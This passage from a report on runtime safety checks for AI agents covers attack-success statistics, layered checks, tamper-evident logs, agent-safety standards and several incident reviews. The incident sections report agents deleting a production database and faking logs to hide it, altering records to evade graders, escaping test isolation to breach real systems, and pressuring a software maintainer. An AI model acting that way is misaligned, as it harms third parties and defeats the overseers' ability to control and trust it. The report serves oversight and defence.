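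An agent can complete a task after a mistaken refusal by finding another way, and it can fail without any refusal, as CaMeL's agents did when their programs had no branch for missing data. Task completion therefore doesn't show how often the checker refused legitimate actions. It measures what users lose, while the rate of false refusals helps the people who maintain the rules find those that need changing. Someone also has to read the refused actions, because the organisation may want some of the refusals in "harmless" runs, as with the file edits that Tether blocked.

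Task completion also needs a baseline, ideally from the same agent without enforcement, both with and without attacks. An attack can distract an agent from its task even when the attacker doesn't achieve their goal. *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents in real software environments, scores the safety of the outcome, the agent's awareness of the danger and the completion of the task. It omits the task score when the agent lacked the information to do the legitimate work. It also combines the scores into an overall figure, which is convenient for ranking agents but can hide the fact that a safe agent completes very little of its work.

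### Reading a success rate

The same test can produce very different percentages depending on what the tester counts. In the second Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The rate per attempt is useful for comparing models that faced similar attackers, but the rate per scenario is more relevant to an organisation whose agent resembles one of those 13 scenarios, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. The first competition measured success per user session and found an average of 12.7%, whereas dividing its successes by its attempts gives about 3.4%.

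Attackers can also try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.047, this formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, presumably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. To know the risk from a persistent attacker, a tester therefore has to measure repeated attempts, because the single-attempt rate understates that risk and the formula can overstate it.

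None of the attacks in Elba's 735 runs succeeded. If the runs had been independent samples, this result would be consistent (at 95% confidence) with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Because the runs reuse a limited set of tasks and attacks, they provide less information than independent samples would, and they provide no evidence about attacks outside the set. Anderson made this point about tiger teams in 1972. For a fixed rule, analysing the program can justify a stronger claim than any number of failed attacks, as Tether's proofs do within their assumptions. When such proofs exist, testing is most useful for trying to break the assumptions they rely on.

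Scoring errors matter more as attack success rates approach zero. In the Elba study, a fault in one AgentDojo task affected 29 of 2,940 runs, and manual review found no security violation in any of them. Those 29 runs are about 1% of the total, which is higher than the attack success rate for some recent models.

A success rate also counts every successful attack equally. Aljumaily and colleagues rated the worst action in each simulated episode for harm, from 0 to 10. A fully compromised model got past the strictest checker in 23% of episodes, but the average harm was only 0.69 because what got through was misleading content in permitted reports and emails. Against a plain list of permitted tools, the model succeeded in 92% of episodes, with an average harm of 7.08. However, the scale rates the tool and not the content, so writing a false report always scores 3, even if the report says that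 a faulty machine is safe.

A test result applies only to the kinds of attack tested, the attackers' knowledge and number of attempts, and the version of the model, host, tools and rules tested. It does not give the chance of an incident next month, because that also depends on how often people attack the system. An organisation that changes the model or adds a tool needs to run the test again.

### Combining the results of several layers

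Bensalem and colleagues, who argue that agents need separate checks at different stages, work out what one could claim about a whole system from tests of its parts. Their first layer (U) checks the plan against the user's request and the rules, the second (O) checks that conditions allow it, and the third (F) controls its execution. The system is safe only if all three do their jobs, so the chain rule of probability gives:

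P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

The second term is the probability that the second layer works, given that the first one did. For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues use the illustrative values:

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

Each layer works at least 94% of the time under these conditions, yet about one run in seven is unsafe. A very good third layer can't make up for a poor second one, because each guards against a different danger. The calculation would be different if a sandbox were placed behind a gateway to stop the same attack, since the attack would have to get past both.

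The formula is exact and doesn't require the layers to fail independently, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Each step in an agent's run depends on the earlier steps, so the recorded steps aren't independent samples and the usual statistical guarantees don't apply. If several layers use the same language model, one fault can make them all fail together. Bensalem and colleagues review methods that deal with parts of this problem but find none that solves all of it. They present their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates that anyone could issue today.

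The paper is mainly about safety in ordinary operation, and attackers make the probabilities even harder to estimate. A probability describes a particular population of runs, but an attacker can search for a rare input that makes a layer fail and then use it every time. The paper also acknowledges that its framework ignores usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action could be certified as safe.

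### Estimating failure while the agent runs

Tests run before release go out of date as an agent takes on new work. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes estimating the probability of success or failure continuously while the agent runs. It models the agent's work as a Markov decision process, in which the agent is in one of several states, chooses an action and moves to another state with some probability. For an agent that repairs software, the states might be "understand the bug", "collect information", "try to fix the bug", "fixed" and "failed".

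AgentGuard records each tool call as a move between states and updates its estimates from the observed frequencies. If N counts how often something has happened, the estimated probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s is:

P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

A model checker then uses these probabilities to calculate the agent's overall chance of success and the expected number of attempts. Suppose that 30% of repair attempts succeed, 10% fail for good and 60% lead to another attempt. The probability P of eventual success satisfies P = 0.3 + 0.6P, so P is 0.75, and the agent will make 2.5 attempts on average. If the expected number of attempts became very high, the agent would probably be stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard could alert someone or trigger an automatic response.

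When the agent can choose between actions, AgentGuard reports the highest probability of success that any choices could achieve. A low value is therefore a good reason to intervene, but the agent may still choose badly when the value is high.

Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and gives no measurements of how accurate its estimates are. Developers have to define the states by hand, and rechecking a complex model takes time. The estimates also depend on the future resembling the past. They could reveal that an agent is looping or becoming less reliable, but data from a thousand ordinary emails includes no frequencies for predicting how the agent will respond to its first malicious one.

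## Recording actions and learning from incidents

After a control fails, an investigator needs to know what the agent did, for whom, and why the checking system allowed it. The agent's own account is weak evidence. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. In an OpenAI incident in July 2026, the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't detect cheating. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it found to alter the tool-call record affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The checking system should therefore write the record itself and store it where the agent can't change it.

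### What a receipt contains

AARM requires a signed receipt for every action, including the ones it refuses. Using the details of Errico's sample record, the receipt for the email to the outside partner would look roughly like this:

```
Action:     email, send; to an outside partner;
            subject "Customer Data"; 10:30
Context:    session abc123; Alice asked for a Q3 sales summary;
            earlier query of the customer table;
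            labels PII, confidential
Identity:   Alice; the agent's service account;
            the agent instance; the permissions of each
Decision:   deny; rule "no outside email after personal data"
Outcome:    did not run
Signature:  computed over everything above
```

If a person reviewed the action, the receipt also records the approver's identity, decision and time. A deferred action gets one receipt with the reason for the delay and a second when somebody resolves it or the time runs out.

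The checking system signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature without access to the system. Changing "deny" to "allow" in the record afterwards would invalidate the signature. The fields must always be written in the same standard form, because even a different order would produce a different signature.

A receipt can have a valid signature and still be false. If an untrusted host gives the checking system a false version of Alice's request, the system will sign it. Receipts are also sensitive. The one above would include the body of the email, so the record of a blocked leak would contain the data that the agent tried to leak. Errico names the receipt store as a likely target for attackers.

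### Detecting altered or missing entries

Signatures protect each receipt separately, so they don't reveal that someone has deleted one. A hash chain can. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, in such a way that even a small change to the data produces a different string. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the sales task, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

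| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the customer table: allow | none | 7c1a |
| 2 | Email the partner: deny | 7c1a | e402 |
| 3 | Email the leadership team: allow | e402 | 19bd |

Suppose someone tries to hide the customer query by rewriting entry 1 as a query of the sales table. The new entry has a different hash, say b95e, but entry 2 still contains 7c1a, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would leave entry 3 pointing to a hash that no remaining entry has.

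Ng and colleagues write the rule as:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the event, H the hash function and hᵢ the resulting hash. (They also list hᵢ as part of eᵢ, which can't be meant literally, because nobody could compute a hash from data that already includes it.)

Someone can still tamper with a hash chain undetected in two ways. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, and deleting the last entry leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Signing the entries prevents the recomputation unless the attacker also has the key. Regularly copying the latest hash to a separate system makes both kinds of tampering detectable. AARM recommends exporting events to a security platform within seconds, which could serve the same purpose.

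AARM requires signatures but only recommends chaining, and only for the session context. Errico lists chained storage for the receipts themselves as future research. A product could therefore comply with AARM and still lose a receipt without anyone noticing. Later receipts include the context at the time, so they would often reveal a missing action from earlier in the session, but not a missing final receipt or a missing session. An auditor should try deleting receipts as well as altering them.

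### Requiring evidence that the work was done

Ng and colleagues want the host to accept an agent's statement that it has finished only when such a record contains the evidence that the task requires. They describe safety as a "runtime contract" with a preventive side, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential side, which requires proof that good actions happened.

The paper calls evidence "hard" if a fixed program can check it without relying on the model's reasoning, for example by re-running a test suite or comparing two database snapshots. Evidence is "soft" if it depends on the model's own text being correct. For a software fix, the host would look for four linked events: the file change, a run of the developers' tests, the result, and a commit that ties the change to that result. For the sales report, the host could require the mail server's confirmation for every address on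 the leadership list.

This partly addresses a limit in Schneider's analysis, which is that no monitor of past steps can guarantee that the leadership team ever gets its report. A monitor can enforce the rule "Never accept the task as complete without a delivery confirmation", because checking it requires only past steps. The agent may still fail to send the report, but the host won't record the failure as a success.

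Of 12 public agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 capture tool outputs and nine capture file changes. Only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the benchmark OSWorld, document a gate that depends on such evidence. Copilot's gate largely relies on tests that the developers have set up. Most of the other systems collect useful evidence and leave the user to check it.

A gate is only as reliable as its check. Ng and colleagues cite research in which 7.8% of apparently correct fixes on a coding benchmark failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests. Looking up a legal citation can confirm that the case exists, but not that it supports the argument. A patch can fix the bug, pass every test and still steal data, so the paper's claim that an agent couldn't produce a valid test run for a data-stealing patch seems wrong. Rejecting the patch afterwards wouldn't get the data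 back, and Ng and colleagues accept that preventing a destructive action requires a control that acts beforehand.

### Permissions wider than the task

Public incidents give some idea of which controls matter in practice. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes authority failures from containment failures. In an authority failure, the agent goes beyond its task using access it already has. In a containment failure, it defeats the controls meant to confine it. Classifying an incident requires knowing what authority the agent had, which controls existed and what happened. The changes people made afterwards often show which control they thought was missing.

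On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

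Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. PocketOS relied on written instructions telling the model not to take destructive actions. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but its API, which the agent used, carried them out immediately.

Crane first wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and also delays the deletion of backups.

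The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer any, while Abdelwahab lists several but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* adds that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. A token for changing production domains could still delete production data, so the delay is a more useful fix than a narrower token.

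Crane also relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what led to the action. The request that deleted the volume is much better evidence.

The hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026 also gave agents more access than their task needed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities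 to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. The activity began on 25 July, but the Institute noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve their exercise in the intended way, though others went out of bounds with correct instructions. The Institute is now adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each exercise in the intended way.

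### Isolation that was missing or broken

Anthropic gave its Claude models similar exercises and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

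In four of the six runs, all of which affected the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. The model had considered early on that the attack might be real, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In the sixth run, an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

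Anthropic had records of these incidents but hadn't looked at them closely enough. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic has promised to monitor transcripts more continuously and check its vendors more strictly.

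OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. From 8 July 2026, agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then used credentials left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

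OpenAI had several warnings. In May an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for one another. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led them to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took the affected installation offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents began using a different flaw the next day.

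Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Detailed records also helped Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

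OpenAI has since stoped work on the research model that was mainly responsible and removed the shared service from that environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research and testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

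Impossible or seemingly impossible tasks contributed, as they did at AISI. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises in OpenAI's test, and such unsolved exercises made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

### The hijacked tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they had compromised engineers' computers over several months and then used an internal AI tool to reach wallet systems. The unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. Binance rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

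Bhushan's categories don't fit this case very well, because human attackers were directing the tool, which evidently had enough access to help them. The attackers controlled engineers' computers, so a check of the user's identity might well have passed, and a check that compared the tool's actions with the user's request would have used the attackers' request.

### What a policy check could have stopped

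| Incident | Boundary that gave way | What a policy check could have stopped | What it could not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A credential wider than the task | The deletion, under a fixed rule | Requests that bypassed the check |
| AISI | Network access wider than the task | Contact with sites that the exercise didn't need | Harmful content sent through a permitted channel |
| Anthropic | Isolation that was never in place | Connections to anything outside the exercise | Traffic on a path that the check didn't cover |
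| OpenAI | Isolation around a shared service | Some of the earlier misuse of that service | Actions taken after agents controlled the systems beneath the check |
| Binance | Trust in engineers' computers | Access to wallets, if a fixed rule required separate approval | Harmful requests within an engineer's normal permissions |

A rule against the PocketOS deletion would have been easy to write, since deleting a production database is one of AARM's standard examples of a forbidden action. Choosing where to enforce it would have been harder. The agent sent its request directly to Railway over the web, so a gateway that covered only the agent's official tools would have missed it. A sandbox that allowed connections to only a short list of network destinations could have blocked the request, as could a check by Railway.

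In the AISI case, agents needed limits on what they could do on the internet as well as on which sites they could reach. Downloading a tool from a code-sharing site was part of the exercise, but posting to the same site was not. A rule that allowed downloads but blocked posts would have stopped the attempt on the software project even if no one had predicted it.

A policy check offers the least protection in a case like OpenAI's, where some agents gained full control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. A check running on such a machine would be unreliable. OpenAI reports that the reviewing model in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested, but that would have helped only if the reviewer ran somewhere the agents couldn't reach and could stop the actions in time.

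In both the AISI and OpenAI incidents, agents in separate runs also left information for one another. A check limited to one session's history can miss this, much as separate monitors missed the overspending in Sterling's example of two agents sharing a budget.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

These cases are public because someone noticed them and chose to publish them. Three of the five came from organisations that were deliberately testing hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so they provide little evidence about agents doing routine work such as sorting invoices. Law firm Lowenstein's note *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

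Most reports also lack a denominator. For example, nobody knows how many coding agents came across a powerful token in April 2026 and left it alone. Comparisons can mislead even when the total is known. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, and Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. However, AISI had opened the internet to every agent, whereas Anthropic counted all runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and the two organisations counted different kinds of behaviour, so the gap doesn't show that one set of models was safer.

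The organisations involved wrote most of the detailed accounts, and they have reputations to protect. Anthropic's report lists ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and most of these differences favour Anthropic. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. Railway admits some faults in its account but also uses it to promote its other tools for agents. Outside reviewers can help, and OpenAI had two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess its models' behaviour.

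Claims about what would have prevented an incident need care. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods after studying the incident, and a monitor that catches a known case may miss the next one or raise too many false alarms. Testing also continued after staff received real alerts in June and July.

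Ng and colleagues make similar judgments about a larger set of 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026. They classed 40 as fully preventable by controls outside the model, 11 as partly preventable, and one as mainly a problem with the model's goals. They present this as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof about any single case. The classification depends on whether a working control could have stopped the failure, and it is easier to answer yes to that than to whether the organisation would have configured the control correctly. A collection of failures also can't show how often the same controls worked or how much legitimate work they blocked.

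## Comparing the runtime specifications with other agent-safety standards

Three specifications from 2026 describe runtime checks for agents in enough detail to build or audit against: AARM, the OWASP Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. A company that uses agents may also have to deal with risk lists, management standards, government guidance and laws. Most of these apply to agents but don't describe a check on any particular action. A company can therefore follow several of them and still not know whether anything would stop its agent from emailing customer data to a partner.

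### Three young specifications

AARM's name came out of product research at Vanta, a compliance software company, according to *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026). Errico released the specification in February 2026, and at the end of April Vanta donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) gives the version as 1.0 and describes it as stable, but the Alliance's *AARM* (2026), posted on the day of the donation, calls AARM a work in progress and warns against overstating its maturity.

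A planned version 2.0 of the AARM specification would extend the threat model and add requirements for teams of agents and for long tasks. In November 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page still described the group as developing the specification. *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), an Alliance draft open for comment until 10 July, maps AARM's components to the Alliance's list of AI controls. A company that already uses that list could see from the mapping which controls a runtime check would cover.

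The OWASP Agent Control Standard started at a security company too. 01net's copy of the launch announcement names Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, as a co-creator, but also says that no single company owns the specification. The project released version 0.1.0 in May under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the text. On 2 September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation. The low version number seems fair, since the launch announcement listed unfinished work on how companies should authenticate agents and on agents that write code.

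Microsoft announced its specification on 2 June as version 0.3.1-beta, also under the MIT licence. It is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free software package. Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit in April and hopes to move it to a foundation so that no single vendor controls it.

Microsoft's format already has two variants. In the June announcement, a policy could allow, warn, deny or escalate, and removing sensitive text was a separate "effect". The Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* replaces those effects with a fifth decision, "transform". Both variants are numbered 0.3.1-beta, so someone writing a policy to remove customers' names has to find out which one the product runs. Microsoft's specification and OWASP's standard also share the initials ACS, so a buyer who reads "ACS support" in a brochure would need to ask which of the two the vendor means.

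No later version of any of the three seems to have appeared by the end of November.

The three specifications compete only partly. AARM sets out what a checking system must do but, as Errico acknowledges, doesn't define a message format, while the other two do. A product could use OWASP's hooks to meet AARM's requirement for interception. The guardian's possible answers in Fogel's account (permit, deny, modify, ask, defer) also match AARM's five decisions almost exactly.

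Microsoft's specification would need more additions. It has no "defer" decision, and the monitoring data Microsoft describes omits the tool's parameters by default. This helps privacy, but an AARM receipt must include the parameters and a signature, so a product built on Microsoft's software would have to produce its receipts another way.

### AARM's nine requirements

A system that meets the first six requirements reaches the level called AARM Core. One that meets all nine reaches AARM Extended.

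- R1, interception: the system holds every action until it has a decision, and an action it denies or defers has no effect.
- R2, session context: the system keeps the user's request, the earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data read, and gives them to the policy engine.
- R3, policy evaluation: the policy engine judges each action against fixed rules and against the user's request.
- R4, decisions: the system can allow, deny, modify, step up and defer.
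- R5, receipts: the system produces a signed record of every action, which others can verify offline.
- R6, identity: the system ties each action to a person, a service account, an agent, a session and a set of permissions. It denies or flags actions whose identity it can't verify.
- R7, drift: the system measures how far actions have moved away from the request.
- R8, monitoring data: the system sends structured events to the organisation's security platforms.
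- R9, least privilege: the system can issue credentials that work for only one kind of operation.

It is odd that R9 is optional, given Errico's warnings about over-powerful identities. A product can reach Core while its agents hold tokens as broad as the one used to delete PocketOS's database. Buyers worried about that kind of incident should probably ask for R9 whatever level the vendor claims.

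Errico has published the requirements in two texts, which differ on what each receipt must identify. The February paper requires the person, the service account, the agent and their permissions. The shorter text on the specification's website requires a link only to the agent's identity. A receipt that meets only the shorter text might show an investigator which agent emailed the partner, but not on whose behalf it was working.

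The website also requires a conformant system to address all eleven threats on its list. These include instructions that spread from one agent to another, leaks through side channels, and falsified data, which the paper treats as only partly covered. "Address" presumably means something weaker than "prevent", but Errico does not define it. It would help if auditors recorded whether they used the website or the paper.

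### Risk lists, management standards, guidance and law

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists dangers such as hijacked behaviour and the misuse of tools, and recommends countermeasures. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released it in December 2025, after a review by a board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Casper and Mindermann report that its countermeasures for failures that spread between agents include limiting how far damage can spread and checking every sensitive tool call against a machine-readable rule.

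That check is close to what AARM requires, but the list doesn't define what counts as passing or failing. It is most useful for finding threats a team has forgotten. The list's publisher seems to share the assumption behind runtime assurance. Steve Wilson, a member of the project's board, wants security to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled".

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessment and how problems are corrected, and outside auditors can certify compliance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, has no certificate, and groups its work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* notes that NIST also calls for monitoring systems in production and for procedures to deactivate those that depart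 from their intended use. The framework leaves it to the organisation to build a way to detect such departures in time, such as when an agent emails customer data to a partner.

Government guidance is more specific about agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI calls for human approval at defined checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits set by the user. A related case study recommends running a kill switch where the agent can't tamper with it. The framework is voluntary, although Casper and Mindermann describe it as "mandating" some of its measures.

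*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a joint guide from several national cybersecurity agencies, warns about behaviour that emerges when agents interact and about failures that spread between them. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is a programme of work, not a standard. NIST has asked the public for information on agent security and plans to produce reports on controls for AI systems, including multi-agent systems.

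In China, the standards committee TC260 is drafting a *Basic Specification for Agent Safety* that would cover an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. In an earlier framework, TC260 asked for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations.

The EU AI Act is legally binding and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. That class probably includes an agent that screens job applicants but not one that books meetings. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 15 covers systems that keep learning after release and whose outputs may distort their later behaviour, and Article 72 requires monitoring after release. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025,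 so companies need to check which dates now apply.

| Document | What it asks for | Whom it binds | Does it assume an untrusted model? | How compliance is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARM | Nine functions of a checking system | Vendors that claim conformance, and parties to contracts that require it | Yes, and an untrusted host | Evidence that a working group reviews |
| OWASP Agent Control Standard | Hooks and a separate guardian | Developers who adopt it | Yes, but it relies on the host | No review scheme announced |
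| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | Policy checks at eight points | Developers who adopt it | Yes, but it relies on the host | Shared test cases for the software |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Attention to ten kinds of risk | Nobody | In effect, yes | No pass or fail |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract | Takes no position | Audit and certificate for the organisation |
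| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process for managing risk | Nobody, unless a contract or other rule requires it | Takes no position | The organisation's own assessment |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Human checkpoints and continued assurance | Nobody directly | Partly, since the kill switch is out of the agent's reach | The organisation's own assessment |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Caution in deploying agents | Nobody directly | Partly, through its warnings about emergent behaviour | The organisation's own assessment |
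| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing yet | Nobody | Not settled | Nothing to comply with yet |
| TC260 drafts | Protection of perception, planning, memory and actions | Nobody while they are drafts | Partly | Not settled |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight, monitoring and other duties | Providers and deployers in the EU market | No, but people must be able to override the system | Conformity assessment, documents and monitoring |

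The launch announcement for the OWASP standard presents the standard as a way to turn the requirements of the EU AI Act and NIST into technical controls. This is true of some requirements. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act needs a point where a "stop" command can take effect, and a hook before each tool call provides one. But the Article is about people being able to oversee the system, and someone who approves prompts by reflex provides little oversight, even if the hook works well.

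### Why most management requirements can't become a check

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) examines how far standards like these can become rules that a program applies to an agent's actions. The ISO and NIST documents concern management, risk, impact and accountability. They don't specify a policy language, an action format or how an agent runs, so a policy engine can't execute them. Someone has to decide what each requirement means for a particular agent, and Koch argues that many requirements can't be reduced to fixed rules.

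Koch suggests judging each requirement by six criteria:

- whether the harm has to be prevented before the action runs
- whether a program can observe the relevant facts by then
- whether the rule is precise
- how much social or ethical judgement it needs
- how hard a mistake is to undo
- whether the system can record clearly what happened

A requirement that does well on these criteria is a good candidate for a runtime check. Other requirements belong in system design, human decisions or later audits.

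Koch's example is a company whose agent compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. One of the company's requirements is that only approved vendors may receive orders. Koch rewrites each requirement as a list of seven things:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

These are the actor, the action, the resource it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the owner. For the vendor rule they are:

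```
Actor:      the procurement agent
Action:     create a purchase order
Resource:   the vendor's record
Condition:  the vendor is on the approved list
Decision:   allow if so, otherwise deny
Evidence:   a signed record of the decision
Owner:      the procurement department
```

This requirement does well on all six criteria. The order includes the vendor's name before anything happens, checking the list gives the answer, nobody has to weigh competing values, and an order sent to the wrong company may be hard to withdraw. Koch adds that the check is much easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and narrow credentials.

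Most of the list resembles Errico's definition of an action and a policy, but the owner is a useful addition. If a vendor goes bankrupt and stays on the approved list, the policy engine will keep approving orders as designed, so someone has to be responsible for noticing.

The company also requires the ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and open to challenge. Koch rates this a poor candidate for runtime checking. A program can inspect the ranking before the agent sends an order, but "fair" has no precise test. Schneider's analysis suggests a further reason, since fairness partly depends on how the agent would have ranked a similar supplier with, say, a different nationality in a run that never happened.

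The company could enforce part of the requirement, for instance by demanding three quotes before any order, but an agent can collect three quotes and still favour one supplier unfairly. Koch calls this a problem of policy fidelity. A rule may be so much narrower than its aim that it misleads people about what they have achieved. Koch would instead handle fairness through the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

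Even precise rules can be too narrow. The company also requires approval for purchases above €5,000, which is easy to check. But an agent following a planted instruction could place forty bad orders of €4,000 each without needing approval. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to total spending over the session or the month. Checking that total requires the history specified in AARM's R2 and, if several agents share the budget, a record across sessions as well.

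Four of Koch's five example requirements have at least a partial runtime check, but this proportion may not hold for the standards in general, because the company in the example based its requirements on internal policy as well as the standards. A requirement to assess a system's impact on the people it affects is more typical of the standards, and no single tool call contains the facts needed to judge whether someone did that properly.

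Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO documents, not their clauses, and has not tested the method on a working agent. The main conclusion is modest and holds despite these limits. An organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls, because the framework's auditors examine the organisation. A company could also install an excellent policy engine without ever assessing whether it should use an agent to rank suppliers at all.

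### Principle 7 of the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus companion report, a July 2026 guide to managing the risks of agents, includes "runtime assurance" as Principle 7, but uses the term for more than checks on actions. The principle is that an agent's accumulated state, as well as its actions, should keep satisfying the properties validated before deployment. An agent that runs for months, stores information between sessions and takes in new data may come to behave differently from the one the organisation approved.

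This can happen without an attacker. Casper and Mindermann cite work from Shanghai AI Lab in which agents that improved themselves through experience became less safe after particular incidents entered their memory. Retesting the model might not reveal the problem, because only the memory has changed.

The report divides the work among several parties. Developers should check new information before it enters long-term memory, keep earlier versions of that memory so it can be restored, and protect the agent's stored skills and document collections from tampering. Organisations that deploy agents should keep sessions separate, decide how much change justifies intervening, and maintain rules on how long memories last. Cloud platforms should contain each session and clear its state when it ends. Monitoring for drift must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. Principle 8,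 which covers interruption, adds graduated responses, from slowing an agent down to shutting it off.

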